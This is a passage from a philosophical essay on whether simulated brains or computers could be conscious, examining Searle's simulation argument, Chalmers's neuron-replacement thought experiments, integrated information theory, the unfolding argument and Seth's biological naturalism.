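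In the previous section's model of protein breakdown, the concentration fell from 10 grams per litre to 9.34 in two steps. Let $s$ be the state of a litre of real stomach contents after two minutes, and let $s'$ be the state of the computer after two steps. Both have a $g$ of 9.34. Let $P$ be the number of peptide bonds that enzymes have cut. The main proteins in cheese have molecular weights of around 24,000, so 0.66 grams contains about seventeen billion billion molecules. Even if the enzymes had cut each molecule only once, $P(s)$ would be about seventeen billion billion, while $P(s')$ is zero. Preserving $g$ therefore doesn't preserve protein breakdown.

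The word "guaranteed" matters here because a simulation can have a property by accident. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a computer that modelled the British economy with coloured water running through tanks and pipes. If he had used it to model a river, the simulation would have been wet, but only because the computer was wet already.

Adding detail to the coarse-graining $g$ doesn't solve the problem. Even if a programmer made $g$ record the position of every atom in the stomach, $P(s')$ would still be zero, because a $g$ that groups a stomach with a computer leaves out what they are made of.

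### Does somebody have to read the display?

A defender of the stomach objection might deny that the laptop really adds, and say that it only changes voltages, which people call addition because they read the display as a number. Searle (2014), in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, held that a computer's answer of 4 to 2 + 2 signifies nothing without human interpretation. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, argued that computers don't deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols must have some relevance to whatever manipulates them. It is hard to see how anything could be relevant to a calculator.

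This point has some merit. Suppose a user of the two-column adder reads every 1 as 0 and every 0 as 1. When the machine adds 10 and 10 to get 100, she reads the inputs as 01 and 01, or 1 and 1, and the output as 011, or 3. On her reading the machine always gives the sum plus one, as reliably as it gives the sum on the usual reading. Nothing in the circuit makes the usual reading the correct one.

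But users can't read whatever they like into a machine. In *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation*, the philosopher Robert Cummins points out that an adding machine could have mislabeled buttons or scrambled wires to its display. These faults are possible only if the buttons and displays have a meaning in the machine apart from what the labels conventionally mean. He also imagines archaeologists who know from documents that a device is an adding machine but can't yet tell how to enter numbers or read the results. They have to find an interpretation that works and can't simply decide that one does. On Cummins's view, a machine adds if there is some fixed way of reading its inputs and outputs as numbers that makes each output the sum of the inputs. The perverse user has found another reading that fits, so the machine still adds but also does something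 else.

Hauser answered an earlier version of Dretske's argument, which required symbols to have causal links to the things they stand for. Nobody can see or touch a number, so numerals can have only weak causal links to numbers. A person deprived of all outside sensation could still count breaths, and Cal can count key presses. This shows that Cal meets an undemanding condition for its numerals to be about numbers, but wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the numerals must also matter to Cal.

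The objection that addition needs a user doesn't rescue the rule that a simulated X is never an X, because the plastic calculator would need a user as much as the simulated one would. If both have a user, either both add or neither does, so the simulation has lost nothing that the original had. A user wouldn't make the simulated stomach digest, because interpreting a display can't break a peptide bond.

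Searle could use the point about users to make a stronger argument. Perhaps sums, chess games and money all depend on people treating them as such, whereas someone in pain is in pain however anybody interprets her. If simulations kept only properties that depend on interpretation, we would have good reason to doubt that they could keep consciousness. But the two runs of Lorenz's computer would have diverged even if nobody had looked at the printouts, so simulations can keep at least one property that doesn't depend on interpretation. Chalmers also defines implementation in terms of what causes what, without mentioning meaning, though Searle denies that any such definition can make computation independent of observers.

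### Where consciousness belongs

In the notation above, computationalists hold that whether a system is conscious depends on $s$ only through some algorithmic description $g(s)$, and biological naturalists deny this. Both sides can accept the criterion and agree about calculators and curries. They disagree about whether consciousness is like a calculator's sum, which a simulation keeps, or like a curry's sauce, which it doesn't, and the criterion doesn't settle this.

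A detailed simulation of a bored child doing arithmetic would produce real answers, for the same reason the calculator does. Whether there would also be real boredom is in dispute, and correct answers are not evidence that there would be. Hauser concluded that Cal thinks, reasoning that calculating is a kind of thinking, but he was careful not to claim that Cal is conscious. William Rapaport, who commented on the talk, granted only that calculators think in a weak and unexciting sense.

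Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's simulation argument "does not prove anything one way or another", because it assumes which level of description consciousness depends on. Even Seth, a co-author who doubts computationalism, shares this conclusion. They are right that the argument doesn't show that computers can't be conscious. But a computationalist who cites the simulated calculator as evidence that a simulated mind is a mind makes the same mistake as Searle, by assuming the opposite view of which level matters.

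The paper also calculates how much depends on the choice of level. It distinguishes five levels at which the features that matter for consciousness might lie: a system's behaviour, its algorithms, the physical causal structure of its parts, its self-maintenance as an organism, and its interaction with its environment. For each level, it calculates the probability that the system has what theories at that level require. It then averages the five probabilities, weighting each by how likely the assessor thinks that level is to be the one that matters.

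They applied this to current language models, using two invented assessors. The optimist grants that language models have most of the relevant features at the first two levels and almost none at the other three, while the sceptic grants only that they pass some conversational tests. With equal weights on all five levels, the optimist's result is 0.397 and the sceptic's is 0.005. The optimist's five probabilities add up to 1.985, about the same as certainty at two levels and zero at the rest. Without any change in the evidence, the optimist's result rises to 0.793 if most of the weight is on the first two levels and falls to 0.099 if most is on the last two. The authors warn that these figures, from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, show how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and should not be taken as an empirically established range for the probability that language models are conscious.

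To show that consciousness belongs with addition, a computationalist needs an argument about consciousness itself. Chalmers thinks that this is easy for what he calls psychological properties, such as learning, which he takes to be defined by their causal roles. Two systems with the same causal topology have states with the same roles, so if one of them learns, so does the other. (Knowledge is a partial exception, since nobody can know something false, and whether it is false may depend on the world outside.)

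Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replied that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. Chalmers answered that Harnad was counting the specific nature of the parts as belonging to the causal structure. In that sense, no computer shares the causal structure of digestion either. In a more neutral sense, causal structure is just a pattern of interaction, which a computer can share without digesting anything. They therefore disagree about whether minds need anything beyond the pattern. Chalmers doubts that causal roles can define what an experience feels like, so his quick argument about learning doesn't extend to boredom or pain. For those he relies on a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a brain's neurons a few at a time.

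## The brain replaced neuron by neuron

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) used this thought experiment to get past a clash of intuitions. Critics of functionalism thought it absurd that the population of China, organised like a brain, could have a mind of its own. Chalmers answered that it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could produce a mind, yet they do. So he considered the systems that would lie between an ordinary brain and a strange one.

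Chalmers was defending his principle of organisational invariance, which holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. The grain must be fine enough to settle how the system is disposed to behave, and he thought the level of neurons would probably do. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin wouldn't share a waking person's experiences. If the principle is true, a computer with the same functional organisation as a brain would have real experiences, just as a calculator does real addition, even though a simulated stomach can't digest a real curry.

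### One neuron at a time

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Suppose that Robot, Chalmers's name for a silicon copy of his brain, had the same organisation as the original but no qualia. Engineers could turn Chalmers into Robot gradually. They first replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job, using transducers to convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back again. Then they replace the neuron next to it. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the engineers remove the chemical interface between them. The silicon region grows, with chemistry only at its edge, until the brain no longer depends on any biochemical mechanism. The chips stay connected to the body throughout, and the person behaves as he would have without them.

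Chalmers imagines all this at a basketball game. At the start he sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache. Robot, at the end, describes the same uniforms and the same headache and feels nothing. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that Robot has the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious person but isn't conscious.
2. A series of small replacements, each of which preserves the organisation, leads from the person to Robot.
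3. Somewhere in the series, then, consciousness either disappears suddenly or fades.
4. It is very unlikely to disappear suddenly.
5. It is very unlikely to fade.
6. So Robot is very probably conscious after all.

The fourth premise is fairly secure. If consciousness disappeared at a single neuron, the engineers could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this. In some systems, such as Lorenz's weather model, tiny changes have very large effects, but even there the outcome varies continuously with the cause.

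Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. Chalmers calls the person halfway along Joe. Joe sees a tepid pink where other spectators see bright red, and his headache is only a very mild twinge. But because he has the same organisation as before, he raves about the bright uniforms and complains about his head. If judging depends on how one's mind functions, he sincerely judges that the red is bright. Joe is conscious, sensible and attentive, but he is wrong about almost everything he feels.

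We know of no case like Joe's, in which experience fades while functioning stays the same. When people fall asleep, their experience fades, but so does their functioning. Some blind people deny that they are blind, but Chalmers argues that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

### The switch

This argument, if it works, shows that Robot has some experiences, but not that red looks red to him. Chalmers has a second argument for that, which begins by supposing that the silicon copy sees blue where the original sees red.

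The replacement can be divided into ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain. If the red and blue experiences differ by $D$ just-noticeable differences, at least one step must change the experience by $D/10$ or more, because ten smaller changes couldn't add up to $D$. If $D$ is 50, for example, some step changes the experience by at least five times the smallest difference a person could notice.

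The thought experiment then turns to the person just before that step. The engineers install the silicon circuit beside the neurons it would replace and add a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of his brain. While he looks at a red apple, they flip the switch and the apple looks blue to him until they flip it back. The rest of his brain receives the same signals either way, so he doesn't react or believe that anything has changed. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's case, because the man is paying full attention to the apple as its colour seems to him to change back and forth. Chalmers concludes that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences.

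He admits that the argument can't exclude a very mild difference, with $D$ below 10, because no single step would then have to be noticeable. He also admits that engineers can't splice a circuit into a brain that runs at a very different speed, although they could run the test on a slowed-down version.

Chalmers claims only that organisation determines experience by natural law, a view he calls nonreductive functionalism. Joe and the dancing colours involve no contradiction, just like a world without gravity, so a critic can't refute the view merely by describing an unconscious silicon twin without contradicting herself. The argument also starts from the fact that certain brains are conscious, which is not a truth of logic. It therefore can't establish that consciousness is nothing more than organisation, and a dualist could accept its conclusion. That conclusion is enough for computationalists,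 who want to know which systems in our world have experiences.

Robot still differs from a brain simulation, because it has a separate chip for each neuron, while an ordinary computer may use one processor to update the stored numbers for all of them in turn. To cover this case, Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons and then gradually taking over one another's tasks. They keep written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work, much like Searle in the Chinese Room. Chalmers thinks the same reasoning applies at every stage, as long as the records preserve the causal organisation. On his view, the experiences would belong to the whole system and not to the worker.

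### Running it on a stomach

The earlier model stomach, which at first broke down 0.33 grams of protein per litre per minute, makes Chalmers's example of metal parts in a gut more exact. Suppose engineers gradually replace the model's pepsin with metal pellets, each containing a chip. When a pellet meets a protein chain where pepsin would have cut it, the pellet records a cut and signals the other pellets to treat the chain as two pieces.

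The stomach's maximum rate, $V_{max}$, is proportional to the amount of enzyme. The rate in the first minute is therefore about 0.17 with half the pepsin gone, about 0.03 with nine-tenths gone, and zero with none left. If the records also include the cuts made by the remaining pepsin, the recorded rate stays at 0.33 throughout. Once all the pepsin is gone, any chemist can take a sample and find the protein intact.

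So digestion fades during the replacement. This isn't puzzling, because a stomach makes no judgments about its own digestion, and so no stage produces a case like Joe's. In Chalmers's argument, consciousness differs from digestion because having an experience is linked to judging that one has it.

A computationalist might object that the pellets change what the gut delivers to the body, whereas Chalmers's chips produce the right chemicals at their edge. The engineers could fix this by routing the pizza into a sealed bag and fitting a tank of amino acids that releases into the blood exactly what a working gut would have released. The rest of the body would respond as if the gut were working, but a surgeon could open the bag and find the pizza undigested. With digestion, then, we can keep the pattern and the outputs without the process, and we can check that the process is missing.

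Nobody knows how to find the corresponding bag in Joe's head. Our main evidence that someone sees bright red is what she says and does, and the engineers have kept exactly that the same. Let $R$ be Joe's report that the uniforms are bright, $K$ the hypothesis that his experience has kept its brightness, and $F$ the hypothesis that it has faded. Bayes's theorem gives

$$\frac{P(K \mid R)}{P(F \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid K)}{P(R \mid F)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(F)}.$$

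Joe will make the same report on either hypothesis, so $P(R \mid K)$ and $P(R \mid F)$ are both 1, and his report shouldn't change anyone's odds. Restoring his neurons afterwards wouldn't help, because he would remember bright uniforms whether or not he had seen them as bright.

Searle could point to an undigested pizza, but neither a biological naturalist nor a computationalist can show whether an experience is missing or present. Chalmers expects that if engineers tried the switch on him, he would report a constant red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. The report would show that the circuit worked as designed. But someone who believes that the switch would change his colour experience predicts the same report, so the experiment couldn't decide between the two views. The argument has to rest on how implausible it is that a rational person could be so wrong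 about their own experience.

Searle (1992), in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, describes a possible outside check. Suppose neurobiologists found a feature $x$ in humans, monkeys and dogs but not in amoebae, and that removing $x$ from a person always caused unconsciousness and restoring it brought consciousness back. We could then reasonably infer that snakes are conscious if they have $x$. This seems right for snakes, but the test wouldn't help with chips. Removing a chemical from a brain normally disrupts its pattern of activity too, so the experiment wouldn't reveal which loss mattered. To separate them, someone would have to remove the chemistry and keep the pattern, and the subject would then say that nothing had changed, as in Joe's case.

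The stomach also casts doubt on one of Chalmers's supporting arguments. The brain's molecules change all the time, and he says that if experience depended on anything below the level of functional organisation, our own qualia might be dancing constantly without our noticing. He sees no principled place to draw the line except at organisation. But a stomach's molecules change all the time too, and its digestion survives this but not the pellets. For digestion, the principled line is whether something cuts peptide bonds. A biological naturalist can say there is a similar line for consciousness, though she can't yet say where it is.

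### Searle's three patients

Searle described his own versions of the replacement and drew the opposite conclusion from them. In one, the chips have all the causal powers of the neurons, and the patient's mental life and behaviour both continue. In another, the patient's mental life continues but the chips disconnect it from his behaviour, leaving him fully conscious but paralysed, like some people with Guillain-Barré syndrome.

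In Searle's remaining case, which conflicts with Chalmers's view, the chips reproduce the brain's inputs and outputs, but the patient's consciousness shrinks. When doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind", but to his horror he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Eventually he has no experience left, though his voice continues. Searle took the cases to show that consciousness and behaviour are independent. He also imagined factory robots that are conscious and miserable, and designers who try to build unconscious replacements with exactly the same abilities. He found nothing incoherent in the project.

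Chalmers replies that the paralysed patient is irrelevant, since his organisation has changed. The horror of the man going blind, and his wish to cry out, must occur somewhere. His remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done if he had been enjoying the view, and Searle surely doesn't mean that the chips are having the new thoughts. Unless thoughts can occur without any physical process, nothing in the man's head could account for his horror.

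This is a good reply to the story as Searle told it, but he could tell it without the horror. If the patient's conscious thoughts shrink along with his vision, he eventually has no reaction to the loss, and his case is the same as Joe's. Searle would then have to accept that someone can be deeply mistaken about his own experience, which he might be willing to do, given how firmly he separates consciousness from behaviour. The robots don't help him, because Chalmers already grants that an unconscious duplicate is coherent.

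### Can we trust Joe about Joe?

*Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) reports that the philosopher Ned Block thinks the replacement arguments beg the question. The two sides disagree about whether felt experience would change, even if the new hardware made no difference to behaviour.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar point against the switch. He considers a case in which the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front are exactly the same before and after. He says it wouldn't be absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience in that case. A process that receives the same signals can hardly be expected to produce a different judgment. Chalmers could agree about the mechanism, since he himself claims that the man won't notice, but he finds it incredible that there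 would be any change to notice.

Relying on Joe's judgement is somewhat circular. Anyone who doubts that Robot is conscious already thinks Robot's sincere-sounding reports are worthless as evidence, and Joe's reports come from a half-finished version of the same machinery. We trust people about their headaches because we know human beings with ordinary brains. Whether we should extend that trust to someone whose brain is half silicon is part of the dispute.

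Still, the biological naturalist has to accept that Joe is wrong about nearly everything he feels and that no amount of careful attention would correct him. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that introspection is fallible. Chalmers presents his argument as showing that the position is harder to accept than people had expected, and it does show that. How hard it seems to accept will depend on how reliable one already thought introspection was.

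### Can a chip do a neuron's job?

The discussion so far has assumed the second premise, that chips could preserve the brain's organisation. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, denies that ordinary computer hardware could do so. Responding to a signal changes how living cells respond to it later, and cells process information and maintain themselves through the same interconnected reactions. Engineers build computers to change as little as possible with use, except where a program requires it. Unlike Searle, Godfrey-Smith accepts that computers can really perceive and learn. He thinks they can share these abilities with us in a coarse sense while functioning very differently in detail. So as chips replace Joe's neurons, the workings of his brain increasingly change, and so does his behaviour, at first by a millisecond or a millimetre.

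In his 2023 talk Godfrey-Smith argued more generally that functional similarity comes in degrees, and that a "perfect functional duplicate" of a brain in other materials doesn't really make sense. Besides passing signals from cell to cell, brains have large-scale electrical oscillations, which brain-wave recordings pick up, and he would bet that these matter. Martyna Grabowska, Bruno van Swinderen and colleagues showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger one, and an oscillation in their brains kept time with its flicker. When the experimenters activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the oscillation kept time with that object instead.

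This is decent evidence that the oscillations are involved in attention in flies, but it doesn't show that they matter to experience because of what they are made of. Block has asked Godfrey-Smith why, if the oscillations matter so much, the flicker of electric lights has no obvious effect on what we feel. Godfrey-Smith called it a good question.

Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, gives the fullest list of what a chip would have to copy. Neurons also communicate through gases such as nitric oxide, which diffuse through the tissue without using synapses. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, is also a signal. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies. Cao concludes that very few things could do a job this complicated, so Putnam's idea that minds could be made of many materials looks much less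 plausible than it did in 1967. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, a 2022 paper, adds that information processing always involves trade-offs with energy, which differ from one material to another. Seth, who thinks consciousness depends on our being living organisms, has a related doubt. If brains don't keep their levels separate, no single neuron has a well-defined local job for a chip to take over.

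None of this contradicts the principle of organisational invariance. Cao says so herself, and Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that if no material other than neurons can have the right organisation, the principle is compatible with every conscious system having neurons. Chalmers had said in 1995 that if silicon couldn't do a neuron's job, silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle. That protects the principle but makes it useless for arguing that a computer could be conscious.

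It is less clear that the details require real chemistry. A lone chip among living cells would have to release actual nitric oxide, which would make it more like the Dutch gut machine than a computer. But once the engineers have replaced every cell that responds to the gas, a digital message could have the same effects on the replacements. The list shows that the chips must be far more complicated than a simple picture of neurons firing suggests, but not that any molecule would still be needed once the replacement is complete.

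### Perfect copies and good enough ones

Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith returned to this issue in discussing Chalmers's *Reality+*, in which he imagines a perfect simulation of his own brain, down to the blood flow. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) asked how exact the timing would have to be for the simulation to count as perfect, and thought the question had no good answer. He also distinguished representing a process from realising it. He said that a computer can't reproduce a brain's oscillations by writing values very quickly to memory addresses, and that it would need a version of the process itself, with the right kind of relations between its parts.

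In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) agreed that a perfect copy would probably have to go down to fundamental physics, but said that he didn't need one. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later than it did while the person still behaved like a person. A simulation therefore needs to be only as precise as the noisy brain itself. He said the replacement argument doesn't need perfect copies either, because it works as long as people go on behaving in a humanlike way and don't start reporting that their experiences are fading.

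Chalmers raised the point about noise at the 2023 talk, but Godfrey-Smith had already answered it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron responds after 10 to 12 milliseconds, and a chip always stays within that range. Any single response from the chip could have come from the neuron. But if each firing slows the neuron by a hundredth of a millisecond, then after a thousand firings its range is 20 to 22 milliseconds, while the chip's is still 10 to 12. Small differences like this could accumulate across a brain. An engineer could program the chip to slow down too, so the example shows that the chip needs a better model of the neuron. It leaves open whether a good enough model is feasible.

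Chalmers's weaker requirement also seems to be enough for his purposes. If Joe reasons well and insists that the uniforms are bright while seeing a dull pink, he is badly wrong about his experience, and a millisecond's difference in timing doesn't explain the error. Godfrey-Smith's objection would succeed if the changes inside Joe grew so large that he no longer thought in anything like the old way. Godfrey-Smith expects the changes to be small at first and then large, but nobody has the evidence to say how large.

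On realisation, Chalmers extended to the oscillations his earlier point that a running model has real causes and effects. He thought a computer could replicate the oscillations at some level of abstraction, and that the remaining disagreement was about which level matters for consciousness. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) replied that he had never supposed simulated people must be perfect copies of real ones. He had attacked the idea of perfect copies because Chalmers's arguments for substrate neutrality used it as a premise. He put the probability that simulations could have roughly humanlike experience at 10 per cent.

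The argument depends heavily on how detailed the simulation is. A model that tracks only when neurons fire would leave out the gases and astrocytes that Cao discusses. A model of every atom would include them, and its simulated neurons would change with use, so nobody could object that it left out information about the chemistry.

The replacement argument is harder to run at that level, though. Engineers can't swap a carbon atom for a chip, because a chip can't form the same bonds with its neighbours. They would have to replace a region of the brain with a computer that calculated what the region's atoms would do and drove transducers at the region's edge. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A computer that fell behind the living tissue around it would disrupt the organisation it was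 meant to preserve, unless the engineers could slow the rest of the brain to match.

Even if they succeeded, Searle's objection to simulated particles would still apply, and Godfrey-Smith could still say that stored values for ions are not an oscillation. Chalmers can answer Searle and Godfrey-Smith only by asking whether they really believe that Joe, who thinks clearly, could be so wrong about his own headache.

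## The simulated black hole and the living cell

Searle never identified the causal powers that a perfect simulation of a brain would lack. Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to name a structure that matters to consciousness and that the simulation doesn't realise. One candidate, from integrated information theory, is the way hardware is wired. Another, from Seth's version of biological naturalism, is the processes that keep cells alive.

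Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who defends integrated information theory, has compared simulated brains with simulated black holes. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has about four million times the mass of the sun. A ten-kilogram computer simulating this black hole bends the space around it no more than it would when calculating a payroll, because gravity depends on mass and the simulation adds none.

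For a critic of computationalism, the simulated black hole is in one way a better comparison than the simulated stomach. Digestion needs particular materials, such as protein and something to cut it. But according to general relativity, black holes of the same mass, spin and charge have the same gravity, whether hydrogen or iron went into them. So a property may not depend on the material and still be absent from a simulation. Someone who argues that a simulation must be enough for consciousness because consciousness could occur in many materials has overlooked this possibility.

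### What makes a system one thing

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* summarises it as the claim that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of information, which requires physical and not merely functional integration. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published the current version in 2023.

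Integrated information theory starts from experience rather than from the brain. According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), every experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms a whole, has definite borders and has an internal structure. Under the theory, a conscious physical system must have matching properties. The theory treats physical existence as cause-effect power, the capacity to affect things and to respond to them, and a conscious system must have this power over itself.

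Suppose two lamps, A and B, each copy the other's previous state at every tick of a clock. If A is on and B is off, then at the next tick A will be off and B will be on. We can test whether the lamps form a whole by replacing the wire from A to B with a coin toss. The lamps' present state still determines A's next state, but the probability that B comes on drops from 1 to 0.5. On a simplified version of the theory's measure, the cut loses $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. If each lamp had copied its own previous state instead, the cut would lose $\log_2(1/1) = 0$ bits, and the lamps would just be two separate systems.

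This loss is called $\varphi$. Its value comes from the cut that does the least damage, so a system's weakest connection limits how integrated it is. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest $\varphi$ counts as a complex.

A complex also has a cause-effect structure. In the pair of lamps, if A is on, then B was on one tick ago and will be on one tick from now, and B's state has similar implications for A. In a larger system, combinations of parts can have implications that no single part has. The structure consists of all these implications and the ways they overlap. According to the theory, an experience is identical to such a structure, and the amount of consciousness is $\Phi$, a total taken over the whole structure.

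None of this mentions carbon or cells. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense we are if it met the theory's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's.

### A computer that simulates the lamps

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in memory and follows them in order, and it simulated the other so that the two were functionally equivalent. They showed that, if the theory is right, two such systems can differ in experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. They also concluded that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even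 by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

The lamps help explain how this could happen. In one tick, the two lamps swap states. A computer can simulate this with two memory cells, A and B, one for each lamp, plus a spare cell and three instructions: copy A into the spare cell, copy B into A, and copy the spare cell into B. If A starts at 1 and B at 0, the spare cell becomes 1, A becomes 0 and B becomes 1.

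Physically, though, the two memory cells never act on each other directly. Each exchanges signals with a processor that serves all the cells in turn, and the wiring stays the same when the computer switches to the payroll. Disconnecting one cell does little damage to the rest. Since $\varphi$ depends on the least damaging cut, a machine with many such weak links has a low $\varphi$ as a whole. *What we are is more than what we do* concludes that a computer would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch (2015) held that even a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. Marshall and colleagues are a little more cautious, saying that computers are not conscious in virtue of what they do, but that researchers still have to study whether any could be conscious in virtue of what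 they are.

A computationalist will object that this analysis describes the computer in too much detail. If we treat three instructions as one tick and ignore the spare cell, A and B copy each other just as the lamps do. The theory allows such coarse-graining in principle, since a unit may contain many smaller parts and take several small steps to change. But Marshall and colleagues add that each such unit must itself have integrated cause-effect power, because otherwise a unified whole would consist of parts that aren't unified. The memory cells can affect each other only through the processor, which they share with every other cell, so it is hard to divide the computer into one self-contained part that acts as A and another that acts as B.

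Here the theory conflicts with Chalmers, who also thinks that consciousness depends on causal organisation. He thinks it is enough that changing A would change B at the next simulated tick, which is true in the computer. Integrated information theorists require the physical parts to have the right powers over one another. They can therefore agree with Chalmers about a brain whose neurons engineers have replaced with similarly connected chips, but they have to disagree when a single worker takes over all the chips' jobs and keeps the results in written records. On their view, the simulation lacks causal structure, which neither a special material nor a better program would supply.

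The theory also has implications that many people find hard to accept. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, and he and Koch say that consciousness can occur in some very simple systems. One can accept this if there is enough evidence for the theory, but it means the theory is no closer to common sense than the view that beer cans could be thirsty.

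### Unfolding a loop

A feedforward system, in which signals never return to a part they have already affected, has a $\varphi$ of zero. In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this result to argue against the theory.

A circuit that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of pulses can be built with or without feedback. One design stores the answer so far in a memory unit and feeds it back to be combined with each new signal. If the signals are pulse, nothing, pulse, pulse, the memory reads odd, odd, even, odd. A design without feedback sends the four signals down separate delay lines so that they reach a final set of gates together, and those gates count three pulses and output "odd". This design needs more parts for a longer sequence, but engineers could build one for any length chosen in advance.

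Networks with feedback have feedforward counterparts of this sort, which give the same outputs for the same inputs over a fixed period. The counterpart of a human brain would be absurdly large, but Doerig and colleagues' argument requires only that it be possible in principle. It would press the same buttons as the person in every experiment and describe the same experiences. Integrated information theory implies that the person is conscious and the counterpart isn't. Since experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what subjects say and do, no experiment could support this implication. Doerig and colleagues concluded that the theory is either false or outside science.

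Defenders of the theory answer that each of us knows directly that we are conscious, so behaviour isn't the ultimate evidence. Marshall and colleagues propose testing the theory mainly in healthy adults and then extrapolating to machines, with as much confidence as the results in humans justify. Physicists reason similarly about black holes. Nobody could report back from inside one, but physicists take seriously what general relativity implies about the inside because the theory has passed so many tests elsewhere.

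The defenders' answer shows that an untestable implication doesn't make a whole theory unscientific. But it gives much less reason to believe what the theory implies about computers, because a rival theory could make the same claims about every human brain but different claims about every machine.

The unfolding argument is a problem for computationalists too. The two pulse counters behave identically but use different algorithms. If consciousness depends on the algorithm, as many computationalists think, then a conscious system and its unfolded counterpart might also differ in consciousness, and we couldn't detect the difference from their reports. The argument would therefore rule out this form of computationalism along with integrated information theory, leaving only the view that whatever behaves like a conscious being is one. Kanai and Ma faced the same problem when they defined functional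 states by inputs and outputs alone. They now consider that definition incomplete because it treats a system and its unfolded version as equivalent.

### What a cell does to remain a cell

Seth takes biological naturalism to be the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Part of his case comes from the theory of perception he favours, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them mainly to regulate the body. When someone stands up, for example, her blood pressure has to rise briefly or she may faint. Seth thinks that emotions and moods feel good or bad because they are involved in this kind of regulation, and that conscious perception in general may have evolved from the need to stay alive.

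This would explain a good deal about human experience, but it doesn't show that only living things have experiences. To regulate something is to control it, and a computer can really control things, as the one in the Dutch gut machine does. Seth himself distinguishes the claim that we can understand consciousness only in the light of life from the stronger claim that consciousness depends on life, and he says the weaker claim is easier to defend.

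Seth bases the stronger claim on living cells. A cell continually rebuilds its own components, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, whereas a car factory makes cars but not itself. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production, and Seth argues that what such a system is can't be separated from what it does. He cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels on neurons that fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. The same spike can then both signal other neurons and help maintain the cell. In a simulation, the number representing those compounds would fall after each spike, but there would be no cell to damage.

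So the simulation lacks metabolism, the chemistry by which living things extract energy and rebuild themselves. This makes Seth's view the closest to the stomach objection, because metabolism, like digestion, by definition works on real materials, and digestion supplies it with fuel. But Seth would accept a machine that isn't made of carbon if it were alive in the relevant sense. He also leaves open whether the important properties of living matter are basic to it or consist of organisation at a finer scale.

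Even if nobody can separate a neuron's signalling from its metabolism, consciousness might depend only on the signalling. Walking in animals is also entangled with metabolism, since muscles burn fuel, warm the body and rebuild themselves with exercise, yet robots can walk. Seth cites the engineer Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure silicon chips. Some of the results worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. This supports Seth's suspicion that evolution doesn't keep function and material apart. But these chips weren't alive, so the inseparability of function and material can't by itself make life necessary for consciousness.

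Seth tries to connect metabolism with experience through the free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Living things can survive only in a narrow range of states. Humans, for example, need a body temperature near 37 degrees. According to the principle, living things stay in that range by minimising a quantity called variational free energy, which under some simplifying assumptions means keeping prediction errors small. A temperature of 39 degrees is a large error, and sweating reduces it. Metabolism involves free energy in the chemist's sense, and Seth suggests that minimising this and minimising variational free energy may be, in some physical sense, the same thing. If so, perceiving and staying alive would be parts of a single process. He acknowledges that both the principle and this equivalence are controversial. His case for the stronger claim needs some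 such link, because a computer can minimise prediction errors indefinitely without doing anything to keep itself existing.

### Meat machines and analogue brains

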